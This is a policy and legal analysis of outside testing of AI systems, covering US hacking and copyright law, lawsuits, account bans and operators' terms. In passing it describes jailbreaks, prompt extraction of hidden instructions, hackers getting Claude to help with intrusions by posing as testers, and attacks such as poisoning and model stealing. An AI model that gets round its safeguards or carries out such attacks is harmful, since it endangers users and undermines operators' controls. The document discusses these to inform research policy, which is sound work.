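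In 2022 IPVM, a company that analyses security products, obtained test results through a freedom of information request. The BBC reported that the scanner could not reliably detect guns or bombs in the tests. In October that year a scanner at a school in Utica, New York, missed a seven-inch knife, which someone used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

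When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it told customers that the scanners would still miss some knives and set off more false alarms, and that they might need extra staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. Evolv had advertised that its scanners would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors, so these changes undermined one of the main reasons to buy them.

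In November 2024, when Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 schools, the FTC filed a complaint alleging that the company had deceived its customers about accuracy, false alarms and staffing. The EFF, a digital rights group, highlights the allegation that the scanners detect only metal and that calling them anything other than metal detectors was therefore just marketing. Evolv agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing. The proposed order prohibited it from misrepresenting its products' performance or the results of any testing, and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

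Evolv's interim chief executive replied that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness, that the inquiry concerned past marketing, and that the settlement included no monetary relief. Evolv paid no fine for claims that had helped it sell scanners for years, although it risked losing some contracts.

The publicity did not stop new sales either. Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year deal worth $5.46 million while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology. Losing that contract would have cost Evolv far more than the $200,000 in the illustrative calculation. A company in its position has a strong incentive to keep test results from buyers, and a penalty imposed two years later without a fine does little to weaken that incentive.

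It is unclear how much the tests contributed to the FTC's action. The agency's announcement describes failures in schools and does not mention IPVM or the BBC. But once the results were public, any school deciding whether to buy the scanners could use them as a warning.

Evolv could legitimately keep some details private, because someone planning an attack could use a list of the knives its scanners miss. It could have kept such a list from the public and shown it to schools under a confidentiality agreement. But the risk of an attack could not justify telling the schools that the scanners detected all weapons.

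Companies also fear comparison with their rivals. An operator that lets researchers test its system will probably have more published flaws than one that doesn't, and a buyer who counts published flaws may choose the less-tested product. An operator could therefore support a rule that exposed every company to the same tests while refusing to go first. Buyers gain from the comparison even when a company loses a sale to a rival.

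### Copying a model through its answers

Some operators restrict heavy use because they fear that rivals will copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival that distils someone else's model can gain much of its ability without paying for the research.

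On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an industrial scale. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They described fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

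China rejects the accusations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes an embassy spokesman who called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. Georgetown University's CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* carries a statement about Moonshot's model Kimi K3, in which China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction.

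Testers face the countermeasures whoever is right. The agencies advised operators to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and described suspicious volumes as thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The pharmacist's five thousand scripted conversations about one drug would fit that description. At a thousand tokens each, they would total five million tokens, far fewer than the billions in the accusation, but an automatic filter might flag her account before anyone compared the figures.

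The agencies also suggested secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers. If the health company did this to the pharmacist, she would be testing a version of the chatbot that no parent uses, and could publish a wrong error rate without knowing it. The agencies said operators should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. An operator can do so only if it knows who they are, and SecureWorld warns that distillation is hard to distinguish from benchmarking or a large business customer's use.

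A rival could copy a model by training on enough of its answers, so operators have good reason to ask heavy testers to register and to make them promise not to train a competing model. Small tests and published error rates don't give a rival enough material to do this, so the risk of copying is a poor reason to block them.

### Reasons that justify rules for testers

One way to judge an operator's objection to a test is to ask whether the operator would object just as much if the test were certain to find no problems. It would still have reason to object if the test exposed strangers' conversations or overloaded a service, because those harms don't depend on what the test finds. If the operator fears lawsuits or lost sales, most of that fear would disappear.

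Misuse can be disguised as research. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to ask it, and her question may be identical to a poisoner's. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had got its model Claude to help them break into computer systems, partly by posing as a security firm doing defensive testing. An operator that accepted every such claim would give attackers an easy way around its safeguards.

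HackerOne's definition of good faith also covers how the tester later uses the findings, so it excludes research done for extortion. An operator cannot judge good faith from a single prompt, but it can check who the tester is and agree on methods in advance. Longpre and colleagues accept that terms of service deter malicious use, but argue that the same terms also restrict good-faith research.

The danger of a test depends on what the tester asks. Instructions for a weapon can do harm as soon as the wrong person receives them, which justifies vetting people before they test whether a system will provide such instructions. The pharmacist asks what any worried parent might ask, and a malicious person would learn nothing new from the answers, so concern about misuse gives the company little reason to vet her.

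Privacy is a strong reason for limits, and courts have had to weigh it in the Times case. Lawyers for the publishers wanted 20 million ChatGPT conversations from people uninvolved in the lawsuit. OpenAI objected, and says the Times had originally demanded 1.4 billion. Judge Wang ordered the company to produce the 20 million, anonymised. She said they were relevant partly because OpenAI had accused the Times, the tester in this case, of manipulating evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*.

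The district judge upheld her order in January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). OpenAI says it removed or masked identifying details and controlled how the publishers' side could copy the data. Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous if its contents identify someone, so some risk to users remained. But the court found a way to limit that risk and still examine the evidence, and OpenAI's figure of 24 verbatim copies later came from the same conversations.

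Ordinary testers rarely need other people's conversations. In July 2026 cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance that asks suppliers to define what researchers may test and to limit testing to what is needed to confirm a flaw. According to TechInformed, the guidance also tells suppliers to prohibit copying data, introducing malware and disrupting services. A tester who finds that a chatbot leaks messages can prove it with two accounts of her own, without collecting strangers' messages.

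The burden of testing varies with the product. A company that charges for each query may earn money from five thousand test conversations, while one that offers a free chatbot, or pays nurses to answer worried parents, bears the cost. Staff also have to read the reports, and if many are weak, they can miss a serious warning. Limits on testing speed, agreed testing times and a fee for unusually heavy use would all deal with this burden without giving the operator control over the findings.

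Operators also have a legitimate interest in accuracy. In October 2026 the publishers suing OpenAI withdrew a study after OpenAI pointed out that the publishers' lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. Readers needed to know about the funding, although it didn't prove the study wrong. Rules can require testers to disclose their funding and methods and to give the operator a chance to reply.

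| Operator's concern | Rule it could justify | Restriction it would not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse disguised as research | Vet people who test for the most dangerous abilities | Banning questions that ordinary users ask |
| Other users' privacy | Use the tester's own accounts, and stop when a stranger's data appears | Hiding a leak from the people affected |
| Testing load | Limit speed, agree on times or charge for heavy use | Banning all automated tests |
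| Distillation | Register heavy testers and forbid training on the answers | Banning comparisons with rivals |
| Inaccurate findings | Require disclosure of methods and funding, and allow a reply | Giving the operator a veto over publication |
| Lawsuits or lost sales | None on these grounds alone | Suppressing a finding because it is damaging |

An operator may have a good reason to object to publishing a working attack on a system it has not yet fixed, even if it would not have objected had the test found nothing. Immediate publication could hurt users as well as the company, which can justify a delay while the operator makes a fix. Once the operator has fixed the system or decided not to, the case for continued silence is much weaker.

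## Can a researcher be sued or prosecuted for testing an AI system?

In the United States, an operator that wants to stop an outside test can sue the tester for breaking its terms of service, accessing its computers without authorisation, or getting around a technical lock on copyrighted software. Unauthorised access is also a federal crime, and so is wilfully getting around such a lock for profit. A researcher who opens an account in her own name and types questions into the system is very unlikely to be prosecuted, especially since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) narrowed the federal law on unauthorised access. The operator can still sue her, and its strongest claim will often be breach of contract.

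### What counts as hacking

The CFAA applies to practically any computer connected to the internet, and two of its prohibitions matter most to people who test AI systems.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding "authorized access". A person accesses a computer without authorisation if she has no permission to use it, and exceeds authorised access if she has permission but obtains information there that she is not entitled to obtain. A stranger who guesses a nurse's password and reads a health company's records has accessed the computer without authorisation. A customer who logs in as herself and finds a way into another customer's chats has exceeded her authorised access.

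The other prohibition covers intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a program, code or command. Damage here means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Prosecutors have used this provision against people who flooded a computer with traffic until it stopped working.

Obtaining information unlawfully can bring anything from a fine to ten years in prison. A company that suffers damage or loss can also sue, but it must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

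Courts long disagreed about whether customers could be sued or prosecuted if they had permission to use a computer but broke the rules for using it. The pharmacist is in that position if the health company lets her chat with its bot but prohibits the script she needs for five thousand conversations.

### Attacks on machine learning before Van Buren

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined how this disagreement affected people who attack AI systems to study them. Four federal appeals courts, whose regions include Texas, Illinois and Massachusetts, read the law broadly. There, someone could exceed authorised access by using a computer for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking a policy or contract. Three other appeals courts, whose regions include New York and California, read it narrowly and required the person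 to get past a technical barrier.

The authors imagined a paying customer of an image-recognition service who knows nothing about the model's inner workings and can only send it queries. They based the customer's contract on Google's terms for its APIs, which prohibited reverse engineering, disrupting the service, scraping and making derivative works. The table gives their view of whether each attack would break the law.

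| Attack | What the attacker does | Unlawful access, narrow reading | Unlawful access, broad reading | Unlawful damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input to get the answer she wants | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | Infers hidden features of the model or its private training data | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | Infers whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
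| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task it was not built for | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the data the model learns from | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model while others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software exploit | Uses an ordinary bug in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

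On the narrow reading, six of the eight attacks are not unlawful access, because the attacker never gets past a technical barrier. On the broad reading, only evasion is clearly safe, and only if the contract doesn't prohibit it. In one example of evasion, researchers added noise to X-rays so that a model classified abnormal ones as normal, which Google's terms did not prohibit. A jailbreak works in much the same way, but OpenAI's current terms prohibit bypassing safety measures. If those terms had applied in 2020, a jailbreak could have been a federal crime in Texas but lawful under the same statute in California.

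The paper is less convincing on reprogramming. In its example, researchers used special queries to get an image classifier to count squares. Siva Kumar and colleagues reasoned that these queries were commands that impaired the system's integrity, which would make them unlawful damage. But the classifier works just as well for the next customer. The paper also treats an altered X-ray as harmless, and it is hard to see why a special query would damage a system if an altered X-ray doesn't.

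Poisoning is different because it changes the answers other people get. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of launch after users taught it to post racist comments. If the health company retrains its chatbot on customers' ratings, the pharmacist should not rate any answers during her five thousand conversations.

The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and that this would improve security because operators that could no longer rely on their terms would have to build better technical protections. It also argued that long lists of forbidden uses mostly deter honest researchers, since a serious attacker won't stop for a contract clause. A company that lost money could still sue for breach of contract.

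### What the Supreme Court decided

They were right about the court. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. He used his valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was allowed to retrieve licence-plate records, so his bad motive did not make the search a crime under this law. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it.

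Much of the argument was about the word "so" in the statute, which defines exceeding authorised access as obtaining information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as covering every explicit condition on the person's access, including its purpose. The majority thought it referred only to the method the statute had just described, using a computer one is allowed to access. The majority also said the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people, including employees who checked sports scores at work. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet who has permission to park a customer's car and takes it for a joyride.

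The pharmacist's script looks safe under the majority's test, because it collects answers she could have got by typing, from a part of the system open to her. A tester who tricks the chatbot into showing her another customer's messages has obtained something from an area closed to her, even if all she did was type. The company's hidden instructions to the model are harder to classify. Customers aren't supposed to see them, but the program that answers customers reads them every time, and no password protects them.

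In a footnote, the court left open the large question of whether only technical barriers count as closed gates, or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" do too. In *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, Schneier (2021), who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, called the ruling good for security researchers. He found the footnote confusing because he thought the ruling had addressed exactly that question.

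An operator could try to use the footnote by phrasing its rule against scripts as a limit on access, such as "you may not access the service by automated means". That argument would be weak because the majority objected to making a crime depend on how an employer phrased its policy. The footnote is more useful to an operator whose contract excludes someone completely, such as a rival, or a customer whose account the operator has closed.

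### Closed accounts and borrowed ones

Lower courts have since had to decide what counts as a gate. In 2022 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states ruled in a case about hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The court found that hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA, because anyone could see the profiles and so there was no gate. Unlike those profiles, a chatbot that requires a login has a gate.

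In 2016 the same court ruled on a site that required a login, in a case between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures. It held that breaking Facebook's terms was not enough to violate the CFAA. But Power continued after Facebook had sent it a letter withdrawing permission and blocked Power's internet address, and the court held that this was access without authorisation. The court distinguished this ruling when it decided the hiQ case, but did not abandon it.

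A researcher should therefore take a closed account seriously. If the health company emailed the pharmacist to say that she may no longer use its chatbot, signing up again with a different address would probably expose her to more risk under the CFAA than all five thousand of her conversations.

An account holder's permission may not protect a researcher from a lawsuit. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that Amazon was likely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court then put her order on hold. In that case the AI system was using the site rather than being tested, and Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. But a researcher who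 used volunteers' accounts to compare what a chatbot tells different people could face the same argument if the operator had told her to stop.

The requirement to show a loss protects small-scale testers better than any of these distinctions. In January 2025 a judge in Delaware threw out a jury's verdict for the airline Ryanair against Booking.com because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 in qualifying losses. The Supreme Court noted in Van Buren that the statute's definitions of damage and loss concern technological harm, such as corrupted files. A company whose only injury is an embarrassing article would struggle to meet those definitions, although it can sometimes count the cost of investigating an intrusion as a loss.

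### The Justice Department's policy on researchers

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Under the department's definition, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. She must also use what she learns mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer.

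The department's previous policy, from 2014, was much weaker. As the Supreme Court pointed out, it said only that charges "may not be warranted" against someone who had merely broken a website's terms.

The pharmacist's work may not count as security research, because the flaw she suspects is not a vulnerability. The same is true of tests for racial bias or harmful content. However, under another part of the 2022 policy, breaking terms of service is not enough by itself to justify charges. Its examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites, which is how researchers often test for discrimination. That part would cover the pharmacist's script even if her work is not security research.

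The gap in legal protection affects researchers who get past a technical barrier to look for bias. They have done more than break the terms of service, and they may not have been looking for a security flaw.

The Justice Department's policy binds only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can bring charges under state computer-crime laws, and a company can still sue unless it has waived its claims in advance. A defendant cannot enforce the policy in court, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress.

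### The AI exemption that the Copyright Office refused

Section 1201 of the DMCA was written to address film and software piracy, but a person can violate it without copying anything, by bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the prohibition is harming lawful uses of copyrighted works, or is likely to.

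Security researchers already have an exemption, but it covers only devices they have lawfully acquired, or computers whose owner or operator has authorised the work. It would let the pharmacist examine the software inside a talking toy she had bought. To examine a chatbot on the health company's servers, she would need the company's authorisation, which it would refuse if it wanted to stop her.

In the round of exemptions that ended in 2024, petitioners asked for a new exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, including bias and harmful output. Speakers at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) included HackerOne, the industry group Hacking Policy Council, and Longpre, who appeared in support of academic researchers. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office in favour of protecting this research, as Cohen describes in *HackerOne Applauds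 Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*. The Justice Department's computer-crime section also wrote in support of good-faith research into harmful AI output.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian followed her advice. She accepted that the research mattered but, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, found that the researchers' problems "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. An exemption from copyright law would not restore a researcher's account that an operator had closed for breaking its terms.

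The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Register on exemptions, disagreed. Law360 reports that the NTIA would have supported an AI exemption similar to the one for security research.

The refusal was still useful to researchers because the Register, in explaining why an exemption would not help, concluded that several common research methods do not violate section 1201. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, these include using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails and opening a new account after losing access to an old one. The centre runs the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for the clarification, so it had reason to present the outcome as a success. Cohen also wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling had reduced the legal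 risk.

The Register's conclusion about jailbreaks makes sense. Section 1201 protects measures that control access to a copyrighted work, and a person who jailbreaks a chatbot already has access to it and only changes which answers it produces. The conclusion about new accounts gives researchers limited protection, because the CFAA still applies. A banned researcher who signs up again may have accessed the computer without authorisation even if she bypassed no measure protected by section 1201.

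It was a partial win because the Register's view does not bind a judge, whereas an exemption would have. Companies are also still trying to use section 1201 against automated access. Google used it to sue SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results and sells them through its own API. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* reports that a judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but left Google free to refile.

### The proceeding that opened in June 2026

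In 2024 the Copyright Office stressed that its refusals were not judgments about the value of the activity, and that petitioners could try again in the next round with more evidence. That round, now under way, opened in June 2026 and accepted petitions until 24 August, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one concerning medical device repair.

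*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the exemption for security research is among those due for renewal. If renewed, it would run from October 2027 to October 2030 and would still require the operator's authorisation.

The Office sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Gayed names only some of them, which concern captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair, not AI research. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The deadline for petitions has passed, so any AI research exemption that no petition has requested will probably have to wait until 2030.

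Gayed quotes the Office as agreeing in the notice that an existing exemption for text and data mining lets researchers at nonprofit institutions break locks to compile training data for AI models. A university researcher can therefore have an explicit exemption for breaking the lock on an e-book to train a model, but not for breaking a lock to test whether someone else's model is biased.

### Breach of contract

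An operator can avoid most of these difficulties by suing for breach of contract. It then has to prove only that the tester accepted its terms and broke them, not that anyone hacked anything.

Although hiQ had succeeded against LinkedIn on the CFAA, a trial judge found in November 2022 that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake accounts. The following month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it and agreed to stop.

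That case was about a business built on scraping. An operator could claim far less over a small test, because contract damages normally compensate for loss. If each of the pharmacist's conversations cost the health company two cents to run, all five thousand would have cost it $100. The company's main loss would come from customers who left after reading her findings, and that money is much harder to recover.

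In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports about hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the group had scraped posts in breach of its terms and violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case. He found that X was trying to punish the group for what it had said, and could not use a contract claim to collect damages for the effects of that speech. X appealed.

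The decision is encouraging for anyone who publishes unwelcome test results. But it relied partly on a California law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, and many states have weaker laws of this kind or none.

### AI companies as plaintiffs

Microsoft filed a suit in December 2024 that could be mistaken for an attack on jailbreaking. It accused a group of getting past the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, and of making harmful images. It sued under the CFAA, the DMCA and the federal racketeering law. Two months later it named four of the defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that the images included sexual pictures of celebrities.

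But Microsoft also accused the group of using API keys stolen from paying customers and of selling the access to others. An API key works like a password, so using a stolen one is access without authorisation under any reading of the CFAA. The suit is therefore a poor guide to the legal risk for a researcher who tries a jailbreak through her own account, though its DMCA claim could matter more to honest testers. If a court agreed that a safety filter is a lock on a copyrighted work, which would go against the Copyright Office's conclusion about jailbreak prompts, the rule would apply to honest testers as well as thieves.

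Another case comes closer to ordinary testing. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that people at Pathway got past its sign-up check with a doctor's registration number that was not theirs, then typed prompts meant to make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Its claims were breach of its terms, theft of trade secrets, and violations of the CFAA and the DMCA.

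OpenEvidence's complaint gives only its own side, and the company was suing a rival that it accused of stealing its technology. But researchers also try to extract hidden instructions, and the pharmacist might want to see the ones given to the health company's chatbot to find out what caused the dosing advice. If the chatbot were open only to doctors and she borrowed a colleague's registration number to get in, the health company could make much the same allegations against her.

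### Fear of lawsuits and actual lawsuits

Researchers' fear of legal action is well documented, though most of the evidence predates today's chatbots. In a survey that an NTIA working group published in 2016, 60% of the 414 security researchers who responded gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. The respondents were volunteers, so they may have been more worried than most researchers. The result also doesn't show how many had been threatened or sued, because the question was about what might deter them.

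Some security researchers have been sued. In 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's public transport system and planned to present them at a hacking conference. The transport authority sued under the CFAA and obtained an order that stopped the talk. Ten days later, after the conference had ended, another judge let the order lapse because he doubted that giving a talk counted as sending a command to a computer.

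Other researchers have gone to court before running their tests. In 2016, academics who wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test them for discrimination asked a federal court to rule that they could not be prosecuted for it. Four years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the court decided that their plans would not violate the CFAA, as Siva Kumar and colleagues note. Nobody had charged the academics, but they had some reason to fear prosecution. The Supreme Court later cited Justice Department testimony from the case that the government could prosecute people for breaking terms of service even when the harm was trivial.

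Nobody has a good count of legal threats against researchers. The volunteer project disclose.io publicly lists dozens of cases going back to about 2000, but researchers who quietly drop their work after receiving a lawyer's letter usually don't appear on the list, and they don't appear in court records either. Lawsuit counts therefore understate the law's effect, and surveys of researchers' fear of legal action probably overstate how often companies act.

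In the disputes described here, the companies that went to court over AI systems sued alleged thieves, competitors and businesses that automated access to their sites, but not independent researchers who had tested a chatbot for safety. That should reassure the pharmacist somewhat, but she would still be taking a risk that the company could bear much more easily. If there is one chance in a thousand that it sues her, and a defence would cost $150,000, her expected cost is only $150. But she can't afford $150,000, and she earns nothing from the test. In 2023 Google helped start the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a nonprofit that pays the legal fees of some good-faith researchers in this position.

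## How do terms of service and account bans limit testing?

Operators reserve the right in their terms of service to close a researcher's account, and the same terms often prohibit the methods a careful tester would use. An operator can close an account whether or not the researcher has broken any law. Doing so costs almost nothing, takes effect at once and needs no judge's approval, whereas suing her would require the operator to hire lawyers, prove its case and accept some publicity.

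### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

The best-known case predates ChatGPT. In September 2020, researchers at New York University (NYU) opened the Ad Observatory, a public source of information about political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, which recorded the political ads they saw and how advertisers had targeted those ads. According to The Verge's *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (2021), the researchers said Facebook offered no equivalent data, and they had shown that it sometimes failed to label political ads.

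Facebook announced on 3 August 2021 that it had disabled the project's accounts and pages because the researchers had collected data by unauthorised means, according to Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021). Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* reports that Facebook accused them of programming the extension to evade its detection systems and to collect usernames and links to users' profiles. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Facebook also said it had repeatedly warned the researchers and that they had declined its offer of other data on election ads.

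Facebook had some reason to be nervous. Tech Policy Press notes that a spokesman pointed out the company had paid the FTC a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a developer scraped data in the name of research. Facebook argued that its settlement with the FTC was part of the reason it couldn't share users' information with outsiders, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook’s excuses for shutting down research ring hollow* (2021).

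But the FTC denied that its rules required the ban, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back*. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had audited the extension and said that Facebook's privacy claims "simply do not hold water". Tech Policy Press argued that the people whose data the extension collected without their consent were advertisers, whose ads were already public.

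The penalty didn't fit Facebook's explanation very well either. The Markup found it strange that Facebook closed the researchers' personal accounts, which they needed to use Facebook's public research tools, but left the extension alone. Any privacy risk from the extension would have remained after the accounts were closed.

According to Flux (2021), Laura Edelson, the lead researcher, said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project had also lost access to Facebook data. She added that Facebook acted hours after her team told the company it was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks bad for Facebook, but the company had been warning the team for some time and may have already planned the ban.

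After Facebook banned the researchers, their one remaining source of data was volunteers, who could still share the ads they saw. If the health company closed the pharmacist's account, she could ask parents to send her their conversations with its chatbot. But she couldn't choose what the parents typed, and she might wait a long time for one who told the chatbot repeatedly that the last dose had done nothing.

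### Seven AI developers in 2024

Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined the published policies of seven AI developers. They recorded whether each company offered researchers special access or legal protection, explained how it enforced its usage policy, told users why it blocked a prompt, and let users appeal. They also named the companies where they knew of researchers losing accounts during public-interest work. The table gives their findings on enforcement.

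| Developer | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users some reason | Offered an appeal | Suspensions known to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No | None named |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No | None named |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No | None named |

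Google and Inflection gave general reasons, and none of the seven companies told users why a particular prompt broke the rules. A researcher who doesn't know which of her prompts caused a suspension can't easily avoid another or write a convincing appeal.

Three of the four companies with known suspensions offered an appeal, so an appeals process evidently didn't prevent suspensions, though it may have reversed some. The survey covered what companies published about appeals, not how many researchers appealed or got their accounts back.

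The last column is the weakest part of the survey because Longpre and colleagues relied on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. They also withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check how many suspensions there were or whether some of those researchers had broken rules unrelated to testing. The three companies without a named case may also have suspended people whom the group didn't know. Meta is a special case because people who tested its downloadable Llama models had no account that it could suspend.

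The survey also found that Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had a more permissive rule. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks through its API, provided that testers immediately reported any output that broke its rules and used it only to document the attack. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy made exceptions for research, but received no reply.

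### Midjourney's bans

The survey describes only one suspension in any detail, that of Reid Southen, a concept artist who had worked on *The Hunger Games* and is one of the survey's 23 authors. In December 2023 he noticed that a new version of the image generator Midjourney could produce a near-copy of a still from the film *Joker*. Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, according to Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who then joined the investigation.

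Over two weeks, Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games in Midjourney's images (*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, 2024). Many appeared in response to prompts that named no film or character. The single word "screencap" produced images that looked like film frames. Midjourney's customers could therefore infringe copyright without meaning to.

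Southen opened a second account, and Midjourney banned it after he reported more results. He opened two more to finish the project and lost those too. He received no refunds. Longpre and colleagues add that such bans quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it harder to open new accounts. A researcher who returns after a ban also takes on the legal risk of unauthorised access.

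Marcus and Southen concluded that Midjourney had apparently tried to suppress their findings. Two other bans fit that suspicion to different degrees. Tim Boucher, an artist in Canada, was trying to depict a "dystopian resort" when he came across a way to make Midjourney produce nude images. According to the Daily Dot, he says the company permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about the flaw appeared. Boucher asked for a refund, his pictures and the reason for the ban, but had heard nothing when The Debrief published its report.

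In the other case, Midjourney banned the artist Justin T. Brown for making fake photographs of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Joe Biden cheating on their wives. He made them to warn people how easily someone could fake such pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023). Midjourney had a better excuse here, because anyone who saw the pictures without the explanation might have believed them.

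Midjourney banned Southen and Boucher soon after publicity, but that is also when it would have learned that someone was breaking its rules. Its motive would be clearer if it were known whether it also banned people who did the same thing without publicity. Marcus and Southen report that other users reproduced the copyright results within two days, but not whether Midjourney banned any of them.

Shortly before Christmas 2023, Midjourney apparently added a clause to its terms that threatened legal action or a permanent ban for anyone who used the service "to try to violate" intellectual property rights. That wording describes testing for copied images, even if the tester never sells or keeps one. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 27 May, still contained the clause.

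### What the terms prohibit now

Current rules differ most on whether a tester can get permission. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT are in its terms of use, dated 1 January 2026, and its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's main document is its *Usage Policy*, which covers everyone who uses its model Claude, including through another company's product. Anthropic has separate consumer terms for its own apps.

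| Activity | OpenAI (January and November 2026) | Anthropic (rules current in December 2026) | Midjourney (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing safeguards | Prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Prohibits jailbreaking "without prior authorization" | Has no specific rule, but prohibits much of what a tester would try to produce |
| Automated queries | Prohibits automatic extraction of ChatGPT's output | Prohibited scraping in an earlier version of its consumer terms | Prohibits all automated tools |
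| Reverse engineering | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
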